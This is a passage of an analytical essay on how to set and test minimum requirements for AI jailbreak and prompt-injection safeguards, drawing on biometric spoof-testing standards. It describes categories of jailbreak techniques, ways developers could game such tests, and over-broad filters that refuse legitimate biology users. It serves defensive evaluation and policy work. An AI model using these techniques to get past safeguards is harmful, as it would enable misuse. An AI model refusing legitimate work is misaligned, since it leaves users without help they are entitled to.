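The two rules can be combined. The FIDO Alliance already uses time, expertise and equipment to decide which fakes to test, then limits how often those fakes succeed. The testing laboratory iBeta does the same, according to its *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*. Its Level 1 test gives testers eight hours per subject or type of fake, assumes no expertise, and passes a product only if no fake succeeds. Biometric Update's *Incode aces iBeta Level 3 biometric PAD test* reports that the software company Incode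 had no errors at iBeta's hardest level, in 450 attacks on each of two devices with three types of fake per device. Even if all 450 attacks were independent, the true error rate on each device could be as high as 0.7%.

The FIDO Alliance has revised its limits repeatedly. A draft from January 2018 required an accept rate below 20% for most types of fake but allowed up to 50% for the rest. Version 2.0 set a 7% limit in 2020, and a year later the Alliance added the easier 15% tier. In 2023 it added deepfake videos shown on a screen to the test. ISO also raised the recommended minimum in its guidance for mobile devices from three types of fake to six (ISO, 2024).

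### When attacks aren't physical or well known

Testing by type works best when there are few practical ways to make a fake and testers know most of them. The 2020 commenter made this point to NIST, arguing that a fixed set of tests suits threats that don't change, but not attacks that use stolen or synthetic digital images.

The FIDO Alliance's laboratories even send manufacturers the recipes for the fakes well before testing. A manufacturer could then tune its reader to those recipes, much as Redwood's classifier may have learned the style of its contractors' examples. The rules partly guard against this by requiring four of the eight Level B types of fake to be tailored to the reader's technology. Android's testers also adapt their attacks, starting with a calibration phase to find the most effective way to present a fake.

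Caps on attempts work when the attacker needs physical access to a particular device. A thief who uses up three tries on a stolen phone can't get a second copy of it, but someone opening fraudulent accounts online can switch to another stolen identity, just as a banned jailbreaker can switch to another account. Making a mask for each victim also takes time and materials, which limits how many people one attacker can target.

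An injection attack avoids most of these obstacles by sending a false image or video to the software, bypassing the camera. The FIDO Alliance's accept rates don't cover these attacks. For face checks, the Alliance requires manufacturers to document their protections and laboratories to review the documents, but it doesn't require a test attack. NIST's final Revision 4 introduced requirements for detecting injection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

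Common Criteria has a similar difficulty with remote attacks. Its window-of-opportunity score is higher for products that attackers can reach only briefly or have to buy in large numbers, but these obstacles do little to hinder attacks on software that anyone can reach over a network. GlobalPlatform describes attacks that scale across devices as "catastrophic" and notes that smartcard scoring barely accounts for attacks with several parts. It also points out that manufacturers regularly patch connected devices, while smartcards are often hard to update. A patch can stop the attack that an evaluator scored, but it can also introduce an untested weakness.

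## Minimum requirements for AI safeguards

A minimum requirement for an AI safeguard can limit how often attacks succeed, as the FIDO Alliance does for biometric readers, or set a minimum effort needed for an attack to succeed, as Common Criteria does. It can also list attacks that the safeguard must withstand, or require the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A maximum success rate

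A tester checks a maximum success rate by running an agreed set of attacks and counting the successes. In a strict version, the safeguard passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the success rate is below the limit. The result is easy to compare across developers, and a regulator can order a new test after each update.

A developer can game the limit by choosing weak attacks, blocking many harmless requests, or repeating the test until the safeguard passes. Suppose the true attack success rate against a safeguard is exactly at the limit, so the safeguard has a 5% chance of passing any one test. A developer who runs 14 independent tests in private has about a 51% chance of getting at least one pass to report.

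A limit on attack success rate covers only the attacks that the tester thought to try. This is true even when an independent tester chooses the attacks, registers the plan in advance and publishes every result. Defenders of these limits can reply that such steps would fix the other faults, which lie in how people run the test.

### A minimum attack cost

To check whether a safeguard meets a minimum attack cost, testers try to break it as cheaply as they can. The safeguard passes if the cheapest successful method costs more than the minimum. If no method succeeds, the safeguard passes when the testers have spent enough to put the lower bound on the average attack cost above the minimum.

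That lower bound is a third of what the testers spent, so a developer can raise it without improving the safeguard. Paying three times as much for the same red-teaming triples the bound, and hiring unskilled testers makes it more likely that they find no weaknesses. Fixed prices for labour and computation would deal with inflated spending. To check the testers' skill, an organiser could give them a copy of the safeguard with a planted weakness and count only the hours of those who find it.

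A minimum attack cost means little unless the testers are about as good as the attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that "matches or exceeds" the combined ability of everyone in its bug bounty programme. The company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and it concerns the strength of the testing, not of the classifiers.

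The main argument for requiring a minimum attack cost is that it accounts for retries. An attacker who can automate a thousand attempts cares about their total cost but cares little whether the success rate is 1% or 0.5%.

### FAR.AI's list of attacks

Timm and colleagues published FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, in July 2026 with the test results and prices discussed earlier. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered combination of the attack techniques it lists should "reliably elicit operational compliance", meaning specific and usable help, with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

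The list has 67 building blocks. Twenty-three are core strategies, which embed the harmful request in something else, such as a story or a document to complete. Another 21 add material around the request, and 17 change its form, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image. The last six are fixed follow-up messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer. FAR.AI avoided copying public prompts word for word because developers tend to patch against the exact prompts that circulate.

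Version 1.0 covers only static attacks. A language model may help write the prompt, but the attack can't query the target repeatedly and adjust to its answers. FAR.AI has left adaptive attacks to a later version.

The standard also covers only the five severe domains that FAR.AI tested. Timm and colleagues argue that developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that has weak safeguards there probably has weak safeguards elsewhere. But a model that passes in these domains may still have weak safeguards against fraud or harassment.

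Timm and colleagues treat any universal jailbreak in these domains as a reason to improve the safeguards, so safeguards presumably pass only if testers find none. Testers try only 1,500 of more than 100 million combinations, so the result depends partly on luck. If one in every 1,000 combinations were a universal jailbreak, the random search of 1,000 combinations would miss them all about 37% of the time.

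### What passing and failing show

According to Timm and colleagues, passing "does not guarantee a secure model", but failing "guarantees a lack of state-of-the-art security".

The claim about passing is right, since the list omits whole classes of attack. The reasoning settings are another reason to be cautious about passes. Models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more before answering, and FAR.AI ran most models at a high setting. Timm and colleagues call this conservative, which is true for failures, because a model that fails near its strongest setting would probably also fail at a weaker one. But it can overstate the robustness of models that pass, because attackers can often choose a weaker setting. FAR.AI first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, so those results don't cover lower settings.

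A model that fails lacks protection its developer could have provided, because the attacks are based mostly on public techniques, and other developers already block them and have described their defences publicly. Judging errors are unlikely to cause a model to fail, because the automated judge rarely mistakes a failed attack for a success and would have to do so dozens of times for the same attack.

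But catching up may be harder than this argument implies. Although Timm and colleagues write that developers can pass "simply by implementing" published defences, they attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated improvement.

The standard also sets no limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse, so a model that refused everything would pass. When FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, the model still had the very broad biology filter that Anthropic narrowed a month later. A developer whose model failed could fairly object that its rivals had gained part of their robustness by turning away legitimate users. FAR.AI could answer this objection by adding a limit on false positives.

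Developers may also train on a published list. FAR.AI gave frontier developers an unredacted version of its report, and a classifier could learn to recognise the 67 building blocks without becoming much better at stopping other attacks. FAR.AI would welcome some of this training. Timm and colleagues suggest generating millions of combinations as training data, and they call the standard minimal partly because developers can easily patch weaknesses that a cheap automated search can find. They also plan to revise the list. Keeping some building blocks secret and reporting results on them separately would give stronger protection, since a large gap between the two sets of results would show that the developer had trained on the published blocks.

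FAR.AI's best argument for a shared list is that it lets people compare developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which shows improvement but not whether the model is secure by a common measure.

### One answer short of universal

Under FAR.AI's 75% bar, an attack that works on 54 of a domain's 72 requests is a universal jailbreak, but one that works on 53 counts as nothing. (Timm and colleagues elsewhere define the bar as "greater than 75%", which would require 55.)

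The difference between 53 and 54 successes is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. If the 72 requests are a random sample of what an attacker might ask, the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 62% to 82% with 53 successes and about 64% to 84% with 54. An attack with a true success rate of 70% would reach 54 successes about 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% would get fewer than 54 about 12% of the time.

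The bar also does not depend on which requests get answers. An attack that got answers to all 36 technical questions and 17 of the 36 plainer ones would have 53 successes. FAR.AI would not count it as a universal jailbreak, even though the attacker would have every technical answer in the test.

A safeguard could also pass by protecting only part of a domain. If it blocked the same 19 requests whatever the attack, no attack could succeed on more than the other 53, even if those were completely unprotected. The count also misses attacks that complement each other. If one attack worked on half of the requests and another on the other half, an attacker with both would get all 72 answers, but neither attack would count.

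Timm and colleagues chose a high bar so that a few doubtful requests couldn't affect the conclusions. The experts who reviewed the chemical and explosives questions sometimes disagreed about whether a question was clearly harmful. With a low bar, an attack might count as universal mainly because it got answers to questions that a model could reasonably answer.

The bar works well enough for separating models with dozens of universal jailbreaks from models with none, but it is a poor basis for passing or failing a model close to it. To judge those models, FAR.AI would need to publish how many requests each attack succeeded on and what share of requests the best few attacks cover together. Readers could then distinguish a model on which the best attack got 53 answers from one on which it got two.

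### An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer can argue to a reviewer that a deployment is safe enough, with evidence for each step, instead of passing a fixed test. The reviewer then accepts or rejects the argument. The misuse safety case described earlier is a detailed example. Such an argument can cover account bans, monitoring and the attacker's other options, which a success rate does not measure.

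A requirement that takes the form of a written argument is the easiest kind to manipulate, because the developer chooses the assumptions and often the same company writes and approves the argument. Defenders of this approach reply that outside reviewers can challenge the assumptions, and that any single number would leave out most of what determines the risk. An argument is easier to test if the developer states in advance which finding would invalidate it, such as one red-teamer discovering a universal jailbreak in under 50 hours.

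Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic plans "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", backed by red-teaming, bug bounties and other measures. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument would probably include a case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

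The recommended standard is higher for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons. Even well-resourced attackers should be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak" them. Anthropic's example of such an attacker is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The policy describes the attacker fairly well, but these provisions give no success rate, attack cost or number of hours. They leave the meaning of "reliably" to judgement, whereas FAR.AI sets it at 75%.

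Proving that a safeguard matches the initial classifiers takes a great deal of red-teaming. Anthropic compared Constitutional Classifiers++ with the previous generation. To show with 95% confidence that the newer filter's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was no higher, red-teamers would have had to send about 160,000 queries without finding one, or about 253,000 if they found exactly one. They found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, so the test fell slightly short of that confidence level, even if the older filter's measured rate is exact.

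Anthropic avoids numbers because it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which measures will be needed. It has also become more cautious about what it promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now says that some goals, such as high robustness against misuse by states, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve alone.

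According to Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request external review of the Risk Reports in which Anthropic sets out its reasoning.

### OpenAI's unpublished thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires a model with "High" capability in a tracked area to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. OpenAI chooses a measure of effectiveness and "an efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't give the thresholds.

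OpenAI's examples of evidence include attacker effort. Red-teaming can measure "success per resources", which is close to the reciprocal of the expected cost per success. OpenAI also suggests measuring the time taken to patch a new jailbreak and red-teamers' success in creating accounts undetected. Its Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Success rates and attack costs may therefore inform the decision, but the published requirement is a matter of judgement.

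In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called this standard "super vague" and objected that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right aim at any level of dangerous capability. The objection is fair from an outsider's perspective, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company set its threshold before testing or moved it after seeing the results. A threshold fixed in advance could still constrain OpenAI's staff.

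If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. FAR.AI's standard instead ties the minimum to the best safeguards in use.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. By November the company had introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. These changes strengthen the process without adding a public pass mark for misuse safeguards.

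### The European Union's rules

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the rules for these systems take effect, providers will have to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Systems will also have to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, for example with inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum attack cost.

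Another article requires the instructions for use to include the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. This should give buyers more information, but until technical standards set a method, a provider can choose a measure that makes its product look good.

Article 15 would cover an agent that screens job applications and reads instructions hidden in a CV, but not normally a classifier that stops a general-purpose chatbot from helping with weapons. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, safety measures have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. Developers define their own risk levels and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

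The code therefore relies on an argument, as company policies do, and it gives no number for jailbreak resistance. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for regulation in the EU, California and New York, which explains the resemblance. A regulator can reject a weak argument, which makes the code stricter in practice than a policy a company enforces on itself, but two regulators could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

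### What a testable requirement has to specify

The requirement has to describe the attacker's skill and access so that two testers can reach the same verdict. Access includes the settings an attacker can choose, whether they see the classifier's score or only its decision, and whether the developer bans them during the test. Access also depends on who can use the model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released that model only to vetted customers. An attacker would most likely get in by stealing a customer's account or deceiving the vetting staff, which a test of the classifier alone would miss.

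The attacker's budget and the number of attempts need separate limits. Otherwise, a tester could spend the whole budget on a few elaborate attacks and never learn whether thousands of crude ones would work.

A requirement must also state whether the limit applies to the average across domains or to the worst domain. An average can hide one weak domain, just as the face reader's pooled rate hid its weakness to masks.

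Testers have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic observes that there is "no agreed-upon framework" for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so whoever writes the requirement has to specify which questions matter, how detailed an answer must be to count, and who checks it.

When test results are close to the limit, whether a safeguard passes depends on who has the burden of proof and at what confidence level. Suppose the limit on the attack success rate is 0.2% and testers make 5,000 independent attempts. The safeguard passes with at most 4 successes if the developer must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, but with as many as 15 if the regulator must show with the same confidence that the rate is above it. If the requirement is only "below 0.2%", it is unclear whether a safeguard with 5 to 15 successes passes.

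The requirements should set one limit on false positives for ordinary users and another for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, because a filter can block most biologists and still have a tiny overall false positive rate. They should also define when response time starts and ends, for example from the first report of a jailbreak until it stops working for every customer. A passing result should expire when the developer changes the model or the classifier, or when someone publishes a new kind of attack.

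### Two sample requirements

The two requirements below are examples with invented limits, not recommendations for any real system. One is for a classifier meant to keep a general-purpose model from helping with biological weapons. The other is for an agent that reads a company's email and can act on it.

| | Biological weapons classifier | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Experienced red-teamer with training in biology, working alone with automated tools | Experienced red-teamers with an automated attacker that adapts to the agent's behaviour |
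| Access | Ordinary account, any setting a customer can choose, no bans during the test | Can send the agent emails and see what it does |
| Budget | 100 hours and $5,000 of computation per person | 20 attempts per scenario |
| Limit | Fewer than 10% of such people find a universal jailbreak | Attacks succeed on fewer than 0.2% of attempts |
| Worst case or average | Biological weapons alone | Payments, data leaks and deleted records, each tested separately |
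| Success | At least 6 of 10 secret questions answered in useful detail, confirmed by two experts | The agent completes the harmful action, confirmed from its logs |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| False positives | Below 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of legitimate biology questions | Below 1% of harmless tasks interrupted |
| Response time | 48 hours to block a reported universal jailbreak | 24 hours to block a reported injection |
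| Retesting | Every six months and after any change to the model or classifier | Every month and after any change to the model, its tools or its filters |

### Evidence for the biological weapons classifier

The limit counts people instead of attempts because one person with a universal jailbreak can reuse it or pass it on.

To pass the test, a safeguard must withstand attacks from 29 qualified red-teamers. If 10% of such people could break it, the chance that all 29 would fail is 0.9^29, or just under 5%. If the rules allow one red-teamer to succeed, the test needs 46 people. Each person costs $25,000, which covers pay at $200 an hour and the full computation budget, so a test with 29 people costs $725,000. The organiser should first confirm the red-teamers' skill by having them look for a planted weakness.

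A classifier has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If 2% of such people could break it, the chance that all 29 would fail to do so is only about 56%. For a 90% chance of passing, the share who could break it has to be below about 0.4%.

Considerable risk remains even if the safeguards pass. If 20 people this skilled attacked the model in a year, a 10% success rate would mean two universal jailbreaks on average. Lowering the limit to 1% would require 299 red-teamers and about $7.5 million, and that many qualified people may not be available. The developer would therefore also need an argument about how many such attackers exist and how much harm they could do within 48 hours.

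To test for false positives, the developer could run the classifier on 100,000 ordinary conversations without letting it act. The classifier passes if it would have blocked at most 83 of them, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate just below 0.1%. Working biologists would also supply 1,000 legitimate questions, and the classifier may block at most 38 of them.

A red team could test the response time by reporting a new jailbreak without warning and measuring how long the developer takes to block it. OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework, in favour of continuous red-teaming. That method is better at finding weaknesses, but only a real incident or a drill shows how quickly staff can fix one.

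### Evidence for the email agent

A maximum attack success rate suits the email agent because most of its losses are each limited and add up. The limit calculated earlier for such a company is 0.2%.

A good agent's chance of passing depends heavily on the number of attempts in the test. The table assumes that attempts are independent and that the agent's true success rate for each of the three harmful actions is 0.1%, half the limit.

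| Attempts per action | Successes allowed | Chance of passing for one action | Chance of passing for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 22% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 44% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 12 | 79% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 29 | 98% | 94% |

A small test would nearly always fail this agent, even though it is twice as good as required. At 20,000 attempts per action, the full test would take 60,000 attempts and cost $3,000 at five cents each. The staff who build the attacks and check the logs would cost much more, but probably still far less than hiring 29 experts for 100 hours each.

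Testers would divide the 20,000 attempts among 1,000 scenarios, and attempts on the same scenario are unlikely to be independent. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the others. The agent then passes with only 20 successful attacks against it, but any attacker who finds that scenario succeeds on the first try. The evaluator should therefore calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole scenarios, and the requirement should also make the developer fix any scenario in which more than half of the attempts succeed.

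An average hides rare, expensive successes, so the company could require an employee to approve any payment above a set amount and prevent the agent from giving that approval itself. Testers would then try to get such a payment through without approval, and the agent would fail if they succeeded even once.
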